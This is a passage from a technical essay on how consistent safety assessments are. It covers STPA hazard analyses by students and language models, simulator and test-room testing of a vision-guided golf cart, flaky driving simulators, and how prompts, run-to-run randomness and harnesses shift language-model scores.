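The STPA groups found significantly more requirements, and they might have found even more with extra time, since they used 116 of the 120 minutes on average. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the share of requirements "recall", but it does not measure how many of the correct requirements a group found. The three averages add up to 100 per cent, so they show only which technique produced the longest list.

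The small standard deviations don't show that STPA is fairly repeatable, because each one describes only three groups, and those groups analysed three different systems. No two groups used the same technique on the same system, so the experiment can't show whether they would have written the same requirements. The students in each group compared their individual lists and merged them into one, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner analysed only the merged lists. The results therefore omit the variation between individual students, which would have been the best evidence of repeatability.

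McCormack and Read's comparison in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* has a similar problem. Four analysts each applied a different method to the same hypothetical work system, and the STPA analysis came closest to a benchmark. Because only one analyst used each method, the result could reflect the analyst as much as the method.

Merging lists seems to improve accuracy. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, individuals who used Net-HARMS matched an expert analysis poorly, but their pooled results matched it significantly better. However, the researchers had written most of the expert analysis, so the study measured agreement with one team. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* also warns that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms along with hits. The extra false alarms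 may be acceptable in a hazard analysis, because engineers can discard them but won't address a hazard that is missing from the list.

### Language models as analysts

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. The questions were based on STPA's guide phrases, such as whether opening a valve too early could overheat the water. The answers contained something correct and useful in 64 per cent of cases and something incorrect in 59 per cent. The share of incorrect words grew from 11 per cent for the simplest heater to 36 per cent for the most complex.

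The two authors' judgements of the answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, but they calculated it after discussing their judgements and changing some of them, so it is weak evidence of how well they agreed independently. They recorded only one answer per question, so the study didn't test repeatability across runs. They noticed that the wording of the system description mattered. In preliminary trials without the sentence "There are no more dangerous events", ChatGPT brought up other dangers, such as the tank freezing.

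Three years later, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, had models from five vendors carry out complete STPA analyses of an automatic emergency brake, a drug-delivery pump and a drone's automatic landing system. Every model received the same system descriptions, including candidate control actions, and the same 29 written principles for a good analysis.

Their tool divides the work between the model and ordinary code. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. The code then creates four slots for each control action, one for each type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill every slot or explain why it does not apply. For each unsafe control action, the code creates another slot for a safety constraint, a requirement that would prevent it. These were the averages per system:

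| Model | Slots for unsafe control actions | Safety constraints | Principles reflected, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 35 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 59 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91 | 80 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101 | 98 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 183 | 177 | 11.7 |

Tetteh and colleagues conclude that thoroughness varied more than threefold, although the figure depends on the measure. The longest analysis had four times as many slots and five times as many constraints as the shortest, but reflected only about twice as many of the 21 principles that concern an analysis's content.

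The paper calls the numbers in the first column unsafe control actions, but they appear to count all slots, including those the model marked as not applicable, since each model's total over the three systems is a multiple of four. If so, GPT-4o drew about 11 control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 about 46. The variation in the number of slots then comes entirely from the control structure, as it did for analysts A and B, because the code applies the same four questions to every control action.

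#### Consistency across runs

Tetteh and colleagues repeated the analyses with two more seeds for every model except GPT-4o. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices a model makes as it writes, although not every vendor honours it. The standard deviation of the number of slots was at most 12 per cent of the mean in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, and 24 per cent in the other, DeepSeek-V3 on the drone. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same number of slots every time.

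Results varied much more between models than between runs of the same model. For the emergency brake, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 152 slots with a standard deviation of 4, and Llama 3.3 averaged 53 with a standard deviation of 5. A company that ran one model three times could easily think the result was stable, then get a list about a third as long from another vendor's model.

Runs with similar numbers of slots can still differ in content. Tetteh and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of results, to measure whether the same principles appeared in every run. Kappa was between 0.62 and 0.76 for Claude Sonnet 4 and between 0.48 and 0.72 for DeepSeek-V3. These figures don't show whether the individual unsafe control actions were the same, because one principle can appear in many of them.

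In a separate experiment, two smaller or older OpenAI models analysed the tool itself, with and without the written principles. When the models were given all the principles, the standard deviation of the number of slots over three runs fell from 18 per cent of the mean to 2 per cent. Fleiss' kappa also fell, from 0.75 to 0.54, so the models wrote almost the same amount each time but were less consistent about which principles their output reflected. Three runs are too few to be sure of the drop in kappa, but the result is a good reason not to judge consistency by length.

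#### Comparing two models' lists

Measuring agreement between two models requires a rule for when two findings match. An early version of the tool compared identifiers and reported total disagreement whenever the models used different names for the same controller. The current version ignores common words, then divides the number of words the two findings share by the number of distinct words across both. Findings that score 0.4 or higher can match.

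By this rule, "program applies brakes too late" and "controller brakes after a delay" do not match. They share only "brakes" out of six different words, which gives 0.17. Tetteh and colleagues also tried a program that compares meanings. Its match rates were 43 to 61 percentage points higher for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. They treat its result as an upper limit, since such a program can also match findings that are merely similar. The true agreement between two models could therefore lie anywhere in a wide range. The safety auditors who compared the defence companies' hazard lists also had to decide which entries matched, and they did so by hand.

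Scoring a single analysis has this problem too. The principle counts in the table come from a keyword search. When GPT-4o judged several analyses of the tool against the same principles, its agreement with the keyword search had a kappa of only 0.39. For one set of analyses, the search found 13 of the 21 principles and GPT-4o found all 21.

#### What the fixed slots guarantee

The code guarantees that nobody skips a question about a control action in the diagram, whereas a tired analyst going through the guide phrases by hand might forget one. It also makes omissions easier to find, because a reviewer can look up the reason a model gave for leaving a slot empty.

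But the guarantee applies only to the diagram the model drew. Given the two drawings of the car, the tool would create 16 slots for A and 24 for B, and both analyses would be complete. A reader could not tell from A's analysis that the engineers were missing.

A filled slot may also contain an incorrect entry. When DeepSeek-V3's answers broke off partway, the tool recorded eight slots as not applicable and continued. It logged this, but a reader who only checks that every slot has an entry would not notice. In an analysis of the tool itself, by contrast, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 slots and marked none as not applicable. Perhaps every question was relevant, but the model may also have written something just to fill the slot.

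After the model finishes, the tool runs eight automatic checks. These include flagging vague words such as "adequate" and comparing the standards the model cites with a list of real ones. The checks catch some bad constraints, but mostly by their form. For example, "The braking program shall apply the brakes within 900 milliseconds" names a controller and a measurable limit, so it would pass the checks for both, even if the car needed to brake within 300 milliseconds.

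A longer list isn't necessarily better. Claude Opus 4.8's analysis of the tool had 156 slots and reflected 17 of the 21 principles, while Claude Sonnet 4's had 224 slots and reflected 16. Longer lists also take engineers more time to review. At five minutes per slot, reviewing GPT-4o's average analysis would take under four hours and Claude Sonnet 4's more than 15.

Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no practising safety engineers have scored the analyses. Without such scores, we don't know whether 45 or 183 slots is closer to what a good analyst would produce, or whether five engineers would have differed less than the five models did. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

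A fairly small experiment could show how much of the disagreement comes from drawing the control structure. Researchers would give several engineers and several models the same finished structure and have them fill in the slots. Everyone would then have the same number of slots, so any remaining differences would be in what they wrote.

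## Testing a vision-guided golf cart and explaining its errors

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong, and tests can show whether some of it does. Assessors may still disagree about tests, even though they observe the system instead of imagining its failures. Engineers who tested a self-driving golf cart could not repeat their simulated tests, and in a test room they found faults that had never appeared in the simulator.

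### The cart and its two test environments

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) describe the tests in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), the report of a project by British and Japanese universities and companies. The software under test controlled the speed of a modified Yamaha golf cart intended as a taxi on private land. It used YOLO, the detector whose source code Khlaaf and Ryan analysed, to recognise people and vehicles, and measured their distance with a stereo camera and a lidar (a laser sensor). The cart was supposed to slow down when a vehicle ahead came too close, and to stop if the vehicle came within a safety distance.

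The engineers wrote some test cases from the design specification and others from a safety analysis. They then sorted the cases by the environment in which each could be run. The first environment, ViViD, was a full simulation that fed artificial sensor data to the cart's software. In the second, the real cart ran on rollers in a test room, facing a panel with a picture of a person or a car. The room was small, so the engineers scaled down the cart's speeds and distance thresholds.

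### Why the simulated tests could not be repeated

Even on a very powerful computer, the simulator was too slow to keep up with real time, processing only about 57 seconds of data per minute. Simulating the full lidar also took too long, so the engineers kept only the 15 degrees on either side of straight ahead. They justified this by saying that none of their simulated test cases needed the rest.

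Unlike a constant delay, the timing of the software's execution cycle changed from test to test. These changes matter because the cart's software compares camera data with lidar data. Suppose the cart approaches a parked car at 4 metres a second. If the software pairs a camera picture with a lidar reading taken a quarter of a second later, the two distances differ by a metre even though both sensors are right. In the next run, the lidar reading might come a tenth of a second later, making the difference 40 centimetres. The software could then brake at different points in the two runs, although nobody had changed the cart, the road or the parked car.

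The engineers tried to line up the time stamps by making the faster input wait for the slower one, but the overall lag limited how much this helped. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, only a simulator that kept strictly to real time would have solved the problem, and this was impractical with off-the-shelf software.

### What this does to regression testing

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. It relies on the change being the only difference between the two runs. If the cart stops 5 metres from the parked car before a software update and 4 metres from it afterwards, the update appears to have caused the difference. But if the cart sometimes stopped at 4 metres with the old software too, the engineers can learn very little from one run before the update and one after it.

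Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *DeFT*, a study of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. In one simulated scenario, the car has to pass a stationary vehicle and then approaches another waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs it stopped safely behind the waiting vehicle, and in the others it cut in front and hit that vehicle. Suppose engineers make a change that they wrongly believe fixes this fault. If the car still crashes in a fifth of all runs, they have an 11 per cent chance of seeing ten runs without a crash (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). They would need 14 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

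Regression tests matter more for learned components than for most ordinary code, because retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input. In another TIGARS experiment, retraining a network that detects attacks on computer networks raised its accuracy from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but the retrained network misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test items that the old one had classified correctly. The team could count these items because they ran both versions on the same stored data. In a simulator whose outcomes vary between runs even when the network is unchanged, engineers would struggle to notice a change that affects less than half a per cent of cases.

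### How often simulators vary

Later studies suggest that other testers face the problem the cart's engineers had. A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that flaky results were common across two driving simulators and five test set-ups.

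In *DeFT*, eight test generators produced 6,158 scenarios for Apollo, and the car crashed in 658 of them. Huai and colleagues reran those 658 scenarios nine times. Each rerun reproduced between 86 and 91 per cent of the crashes, but only 72 per cent recurred in all nine. A second assessor who reran them once would have failed to confirm about one crash in eight.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin report a higher figure in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They ran 220 short scenarios ten times each in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and found 96 (43.6 per cent) to be flaky. However, they counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any requirement changed between runs. A scenario in which the car hit one vehicle in the first run and two in the second would count, although the car failed both times. The overall verdict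 therefore changed in at most 43.6 per cent of scenarios.

The variation was also concentrated in a few requirements. The number of collisions with other vehicles varied a lot, as did the number of times the car drove much more slowly than surrounding traffic. The number of stop sign violations did not vary at all. An assessor could therefore trust a single CARLA run much more on some requirements than on others, and could trust it less on collisions, which are among the most important.

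In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, so variation on CARLA's scale is not inevitable. Osikowicz and colleagues used a different driving system and different scenarios in MetaDrive, so the two figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the simulators.

### Where the variation comes from

CARLA runs on a game engine, software built to make video games look smooth. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) examined possible causes of differences between runs in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*. A game engine repeatedly reads its inputs, updates the physics and draws a picture. If the length of a physics step depends on how long the last picture took to draw, a busy computer calculates a different path for the same car. Engines also split work between processors, and the parts can finish in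 a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors.

Chance and colleagues ran each simulated scenario 1,000 times, with the physics step fixed at 0.05 seconds and vehicles and pedestrians following set paths at a T-junction. Positions still varied between runs. Their standard deviation reached 59 centimetres in the worst case, a collision between a car and a pedestrian, far above the 1 centimetre that the team considered acceptable. Large deviations can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. If the true rate is 3 in 1,000, someone who does 100 runs has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no such deviation, and could wrongly conclude that the simulator is repeatable.

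Osikowicz and colleagues found that in 217 of their 220 CARLA scenarios, two runs of the same scenario first differed within the first three sets of sensor readings, so most of the differences start when the simulator sets up the scene. An assessor may not be able to check whether two runs started from the same scene, because, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it actually placed.

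The driving system adds its own variation. Apollo's planning module, which decides where the car should go, always produces the same plan from the same input. But it uses the latest messages from the modules that locate the car and predict what other road users will do, and those messages arrive at slightly different times in each run. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) list similar causes for a small robot controlled by a neural network, including variation in how long the network takes to process a picture, which is close to what happened with the golf cart.

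### What reduces it

Engineers can fix deliberate randomness, such as the unpredictable behaviour of simulated drivers, by giving the simulator the same seed each time, but a seed doesn't control timing. In CARLA, Chance and colleagues found that variation stayed below 1 centimetre if they kept the computer's load at 75 per cent or less and ignored everything after a collision. This is easy to do, but they tested it with scripted vehicles, without a driving system that reacts to what its sensors detect. Ignoring what follows a collision also hides whether the car recovers or hits someone else.

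Replaying recorded inputs works better, but only for part of the system. Huai and colleagues reconstructed the messages that Apollo's planning module had received and fed them to the module again. It produced exactly the original plan in about 97 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.5 per cent when they reran the whole scenario. For all 658 crashes, it reproduced the faulty plan every time.

A replay shows whether a new version of the planning module still makes the same mistake in the same situation, but not what would happen next. A better decision would soon put the cart somewhere else, and the recorded messages would no longer describe its surroundings. A replay of the planning module also cannot reveal faults in the cameras or the object detector, where several of the golf cart's problems occurred.

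The general remedy is to run each test many times and compare the distributions of results. This can be slow. The driving scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* took about 13 minutes each to run in CARLA, on average, so one machine would need about 20 days to run 220 scenarios ten times each. Valle and colleagues reduce this time by shortening a failed test to the part needed to cause the failure, and by repeating runs for statistical comparison only when necessary. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the full ones, because they left out stretches in which chance differences could build up.

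If Baidu's engineers only made the red-light scenario perfectly repeatable, they might see the car stop safely every time and never learn that a small change in timing can make it crash. The timing of messages also varies inside a real car. A simulator that can both repeat a run exactly and vary the timing on purpose would therefore be more useful than one that can do only one of these.

### Faults that appeared only in the test room

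Some of the cart's most serious problems appeared in the test room, and repeating the simulated tests a thousand times would not have revealed them. The detector often failed to recognise the vehicle ahead. It labelled the panel with the printed car a "bed" so often that tests involving vehicles became almost impossible. It also mistook some of the room's equipment for a "fridge".

The cart also braked unnecessarily. The distance measurements jumped from one picture to the next, so the software sometimes calculated that an object at a safe distance was too close and sent a brake instruction. After one such instruction, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely. The engineers proposed braking only after several instructions in a row. The lidar was also supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but it either missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly.

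None of these three problems occurred in ViViD. An assessor who used only the simulator would have had no reason to report them, while one who used only the test room might have concluded that the cart was unfit for use. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the simulated tests focused on the control algorithm, whereas these faults came from wrong assumptions about the equipment and its surroundings. Both assessors could therefore have been right about what they tested, but a reader told only that "the cart passed its tests" would not know whether those tests took place in the simulator or the test room.

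The distance sensors had been fairly accurate at the distances in the specification, but their readings varied widely once the engineers scaled everything down for the test room. An assessor has to decide whether to attribute such a failure to the cart or to the room. The engineers also moved the obstacle out of the blind spot to where the lidar could detect it, so that they could test the braking. The cart then stopped, but later than it should have, according to the lidar's log. A second assessor who left the obstacle in the blind spot would have recorded a different result.

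*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and putting more trust in the results on which they agree. This should filter out some results caused by chance timing. But both simulators may draw clean, realistic cars, and the detector would then appear to work in both. With the golf cart, the disagreement between the environments was the most useful result, so engineers should investigate such disagreements before discarding them.

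### Two samples and two verdicts

Testing a detector on stored pictures avoids the timing problem. A network with fixed weights normally labels the same pictures the same way each time, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently from run to run. Two assessors who collect their own pictures can still get different results, because each has only a sample of the scenes the cart will encounter.

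Suppose the cart's detector may fail on at most 2.5 per cent of pictures. Two assessors each draw 1,000 pictures at random from the same large collection. The first finds 20 failures, or 2.0 per cent, and passes the detector. The second finds 31, or 3.1 per cent, and fails it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 1.3 to 3.1 per cent and 2.2 to 4.4 per cent. Their overlap suggests that chance could explain the difference, but this is only a rough check. A direct test supports the same conclusion. If both samples came from a collection with a failure rate of 2.55 per cent, the average of the two results, a gap of 11 or more failures would occur about 14 per cent of the time. The results are therefore not good evidence that the assessors disagree about the detector, even though their verdicts are opposite.

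How often this happens depends on how close the detector is to the limit. If both assessors pass it when they find 25 failures or fewer, the chances are:

| True failure rate | Chance of opposite verdicts |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1% |
| 2.0% | 20% |
| 2.5% | 49% |
| 3.0% | 33% |
| 4.0% | 1% |

Testing on more pictures would narrow the intervals. With 10,000 pictures and a failure rate of 2.0 per cent, the first assessor's interval would run from about 1.7 to 2.3 per cent, which is below the limit. The assessors could also have agreed on a third verdict, "undecided", for intervals that contain the limit, and both would then have reported the same result.

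A simulator produces both kinds of variation, and repeating runs reduces only one of them. Suppose an assessor picks n scenarios at random and runs each one m times. If scenario i ends in a crash with probability pᵢ, the variance of the measured crash rate is:

variance = [variance of pᵢ between scenarios + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / m] / n

The first term comes from the choice of scenarios and the second from differences between runs. If 80 per cent of scenarios never end in a crash, 10 per cent always do and 10 per cent do half the time, these terms are 0.1025 and 0.025/m. With 100 scenarios and one run each, the crash rate of 15 per cent has a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. Running each scenario ten times reduces this only to 3.2 points, whereas using the same total number of runs on 1,000 different scenarios reduces it to 1.1 points. An assessor should therefore usually add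 scenarios to estimate how often the cart crashes, but repeat a scenario to check whether an update fixed a particular crash.

Neither helps if the assessors sample different conditions. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) stress in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that reliability depends on the operational profile, which is how often the software will meet each kind of input. Suppose the detector fails on 1 per cent of pictures by day and 6 per cent at dusk. An assessor who expects the cart to run at dusk 10 per cent of the time calculates a failure rate of 1.5 per cent and passes it. Another, who expects 40 per cent, calculates 3.0 per cent and fails it. Collecting a million pictures each would only make them more certain of their opposite verdicts. They could resolve the disagreement by reporting the day and dusk rates separately,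 so that anyone could calculate the overall rate for the hours the cart will actually run.

### Why the detector saw a bed

After a test with a printed car failed, the TIGARS engineers noticed a lot of blank white space around the car. They thought YOLO had most likely learned from pictures with a different context, and suggested cutting off the blank space or printing a road behind the car.

The explanation is plausible, since a large white rectangle indoors looks a bit like a bed. But Bloomfield and colleagues report no test of this informal diagnosis, and other causes could explain the same observations. The detector also reported a fridge where there was no printed car, which suggests that the room itself may have caused errors. The lighting or the flatness of the print could also have contributed.

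Two assessors with different explanations would recommend different repairs, so it matters which one is right. A simple experiment would be to show the detector two panels in two places. The table gives the label to expect if only one cause is at work:

| Panel and place | If the blank space is the cause | If the room is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Car with blank space, test room | bed | bed |
| Car with road around it, test room | car | bed |
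| Car with blank space, outdoors | bed | car |
| Car with road around it, outdoors | car | car |

If the printed road fixes the error, the engineers still won't know whether adding the road or removing the white made the difference. A third panel with a plain grey background would separate the two. They should also test a white panel without a car. If the detector labels that a bed too, the printed car has little to do with the error. Several pictures of cars would be better than one, and the engineers should decide beforehand how large a change in the share of "bed" labels would count as support.

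They could test much of this with less effort by digitally replacing the white area in pictures the cart's camera had already taken, then running the network on the edited pictures. Every other pixel would stay the same, so any change in the label would have to come from the edit. Another assessor could repeat this exactly. Confirming the result with a real panel would still be worthwhile, because an edited picture may look unnatural in ways that also affect the network.

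Bloomfield and colleagues mention another repair. The detector often gave "car" as a less confident answer for the same picture, so the engineers could ignore the "bed" label and take the next one. This might well work in the test room, and a cart on the road would rarely need to recognise a bed. But it would work whether or not the blank space caused the error, so a better score afterwards would not confirm that diagnosis. It also wouldn't help if the next label were wrong too.

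How an assessor explains the errors also affects the verdict. An assessor who blames the panel may treat the failed tests as a fault of the test equipment and leave them out of the results. Another may point out that lorries have large white sides, sometimes with pictures on them, and count every "bed" as a missed vehicle.

### When explanation methods disagree

Engineers can also use software to explain a single prediction. Many methods score each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the label and display the scores as a coloured map. Two methods can give different explanations of the same prediction, even though the maps look more objective than an engineer's hunch.

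A very simple detector could calculate its score for "bed" from two features that range from 0 to 1: w, the share of the panel that is blank, and e, the sharpness of the panel's edge.

score = min(1, 2w) + 0.3e

For a panel with w = 0.8 and e = 1, the score is 1.3. A gradient method measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each feature. Because 2w is already above 1, slightly changing the size of the blank space doesn't affect the score, so the method assigns 0 to the blank space and 0.3 to the edge. An occlusion method removes each feature completely. Removing the blank space lowers the score by 1.0, and removing the edge lowers it by 0.3. An engineer would therefore blame the edge when using the gradient method but the blank space when using occlusion.

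Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The occlusion result is more relevant to deciding whether to crop out the blank space, because occlusion makes roughly that change. Two engineers who both use occlusion can still disagree. One might cover the white area with grey, which leaves it blank, and see no effect, while the other covers it with a picture of a road and sees a large effect.

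In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that such conflicts were common. One of their measures is the share of the most important features that two methods have in common. If each method picks five regions of the panel and they share two, the agreement is 40 per cent. The figure depends on how many regions the engineer compares, since two methods that each pick every region agree completely.

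Explanation methods, like assessors, can agree and still be wrong. Similar gradient methods, for instance, would all miss the blank space in the simple detector. People can also read the same map differently. If the brightest area lies along the border between the car and the white background, one engineer may see evidence that the blank space caused the error, and another that the detector misread the car's outline. The engineers can settle the matter by changing the background, leaving the outline alone, and running the detector again, because the two readings imply different results.

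## Measuring the same language model with different setups and scoring rules

Unlike the golf cart's detector, a language model can give different answers to the same input. An assessor also has to choose the model's instructions, the software around it and the rule that turns its answers into a score.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested how much such choices matter by having OpenAI's GPT-4o label the same 1,200 questions by topic in eight ways. Members of the British parliament had put the questions to the prime minister between 1997 and 2008. Human coders had already assigned each question to one of 21 topics, such as Law and Crime, and Yorke counts a label as accurate if it matches theirs.

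### Eight reasonable setups

The default setup gives the model a description of every topic, a coding rule and six worked examples, and requires a label in a fixed format. The other seven setups change the instructions or the format. For example, one leaves out the worked examples, one has the model reason step by step before giving the label, and one mentions the historical period. A public body building such a classifier could reasonably choose any of them.

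Accuracy ranged from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But of the 1,199 questions that all eight setups labelled, 291 (24.3 per cent) did not get the same label from every setup. For 215 of these, some setups matched the human coders and others didn't. Accuracy was similar across setups because each gained about as many matches as it lost.

In one question, an MP asked for support for women facing violence from their partners and described a local refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five setups labelled the question Law and Crime, the other three setups labelled it Social Welfare, and both labels are defensible.

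The 24.3 per cent figure includes every question on which even one of the eight setups differs, so adding more setups could raise it but not lower it. Each of the other setups changed between 5.0 and 11.6 per cent of labels compared with the default.

Whether this matters depends on how people use the labels. The same five topics were the most common under every setup. However, the share of questions about Government Operations ranged from 13.2 to 17.0 per cent, and the share about International Affairs from 12.6 to 16.0 per cent. Under three setups, International Affairs ranked above Government Operations. A researcher could safely report the top five topics from any of these setups, but not which topic came first.

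### Randomness between identical runs

Yorke also ran the unchanged default setup five times. Pairs of runs differed on an average of 2.78 per cent of labels, and 65 questions (5.4 per cent) changed label at least once.

These runs used a temperature of zero. As *M-GATE* (2026) explains, this setting makes a model always pick its highest-scoring next word instead of sampling among plausible ones, which removes the deliberate randomness but not every source of variation. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the arithmetic. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With software that made the calculation independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. An assessor who rents access to a model usually can't change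 the server software, so some randomness will remain.

The remaining variation mostly affects close calls. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge which of two other models gave the better answer to each of 500 prompts. Rerunning the judge unchanged moved the overall score by about one point out of 100, but 21.2 per cent of the verdicts changed between a win, a loss and a tie. Of the 105 verdicts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so their effects on the overall score nearly cancelled out. A rerun changed 43 per cent of the verdicts that had rated the answers as equal, but only about 5 per cent of those that had strongly favoured one answer.

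Small differences can grow when a model works on a task in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at a set of 500 programming tasks. They ran each combination of model, temperature and surrounding software ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the gap. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of the text and then followed different strategies.

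Setting the temperature to zero can also change what an assessor measures. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4 per cent of the tasks at a temperature of 1 but only 20.4 per cent at zero. An assessor who chose zero hoping for a more repeatable result would have underestimated the model's performance at its recommended setting.

Because identical runs disagree, a comparison of two setups will show some disagreement even if the change of setup has no effect. In the study of judges, Yorke corrects for this as follows:

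excess = disagreement between two setups − average disagreement of each setup with itself

When the judge was instructed to put accuracy first, 26.9 per cent of its verdicts differed from those it gave under the default instructions. Rerunning the judge with the same instructions also changed 21.2 per cent of verdicts under the default instructions and 19.3 per cent under the new ones, an average of about 20.2 per cent. Changing the instructions therefore added only about 6.7 percentage points, and three quarters of the differences would have occurred without the change.

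The same correction is less reliable for the parliamentary questions. Yorke ran the eight setups in April 2026 and the repeats in September, using a model name that does not fix the exact version, so some of the differences between setups and repeats may come from changes to the model in between. The experiment had 17 setups, but the raw outputs were lost when a cloud environment was deleted, and labels and scores survive for only eight. The results cover one task and one older model, so newer models could vary more or less.

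### Agreement without correctness

All eight setups gave the same label to 908 questions. For 191 of those, the label differed from the human coding. The table shows how often the default setup matched the human coders, with counts calculated from Yorke's figures:

| Labels from the eight setups | Questions | Default setup matches the human coders |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 908 | 717 (79.0%) |
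| Not all the same | 291 | 118 (41%) |
| All questions | 1,199 | 835 (69.6%) |

If an assessor keeps only the questions on which all eight setups agree, the default setup's accuracy rises from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent. The labels stay the same, and the score improves only because the assessor has removed the questions on which that setup does worst. The other seven setups also score 79.0 per cent on the remaining questions, because all eight give the same labels. With a minimum accuracy of 75 per cent, all eight would fail on the full set and pass on the filtered one.

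Filtering is reasonable if the classifier will also leave disputed questions unlabelled when it is in use. The assessor can then report 79.0 per cent as the accuracy of the labels people will see, as long as they also report that a quarter of the questions have no label. The unlabelled questions aren't a random sample. For instance, they include half of the questions about Public Lands.

The default setup differs from the human coders on 364 questions. On 191 of these, more than half, all the other setups give the same label as the default, so comparing setups would not have exposed the difference. All eight setups use the same model and are therefore likely to share its mistakes.

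The human coders could be wrong about some of the 191 questions. The eight setups assigned 480 labels to the 60 Public Lands questions, and 440 of those labels differed from the human coding, most often because the setup chose International Affairs. A mismatch this one-sided may come from how the coders defined the category. Somebody would have to read the questions and the definition to find out, because agreement between the setups doesn't show that their labels are right.

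A model from another company would be a more independent check, but it would probably disagree more. In the study of judges, pairs of unchanged GPT-4.1 runs had an average weighted kappa of 0.76, while kappa between GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.44 to 0.55. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini changed 38 per cent of the verdicts but moved the overall score by only 0.18 points. Yorke ran Claude and Gemini only once each, with somewhat different software and settings, so the models may not account for all of the difference.

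### One review threshold and eight workloads

Public bodies can send uncertain outputs to a human reviewer, but they need a way to measure uncertainty. Language models calculate a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Yorke took the highest probability among the valid topic codes at one position in the output and flagged the answer for review if that probability was below 0.99.

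With the default setup, this rule flagged 36.0 per cent of the answers, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6 per cent, so the rule separated better labels from worse ones. With step-by-step reasoning, it flagged only 0.9 per cent, and the remaining answers were hardly more accurate than the full set (68.7 against 68.5 per cent). Across the eight setups, the share flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent. For 1,200 questions, a reviewer would have between about 11 and 490 answers to read, depending on the setup.

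The lowest figures may partly reflect how the score was extracted. When a model writes its reasoning first, the selected position can come before the final label, so the probability there may be unrelated to the label. The result is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes a model overconfident. It is better evidence that the rule "a person reviews uncertain outputs" describes a safeguard incompletely, because two organisations could follow it and still review very different numbers of outputs.

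### How the surrounding software changed a score

Engineers call the software around a language model a harness or scaffold. It determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Devstral-2, a model from the French company Mistral, with two scaffolds. It solved 63.5 per cent of the programming tasks with one and 34.9 per cent with the other. That gap is almost five times the widest spread they found between identical runs.

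ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each level is calculated by dividing the number of actions a typical human needs by the number the system needs and squaring the result. If the human needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system gets 25 per cent for that level. Later levels have more weight in the overall score.

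ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for the model on the same set of games. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. The other harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, and it raised the best score to 99.9 per cent.

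These are the best results from six levels of reasoning effort, which is another setup choice. The choice had a large effect in one harness and almost none in the other:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

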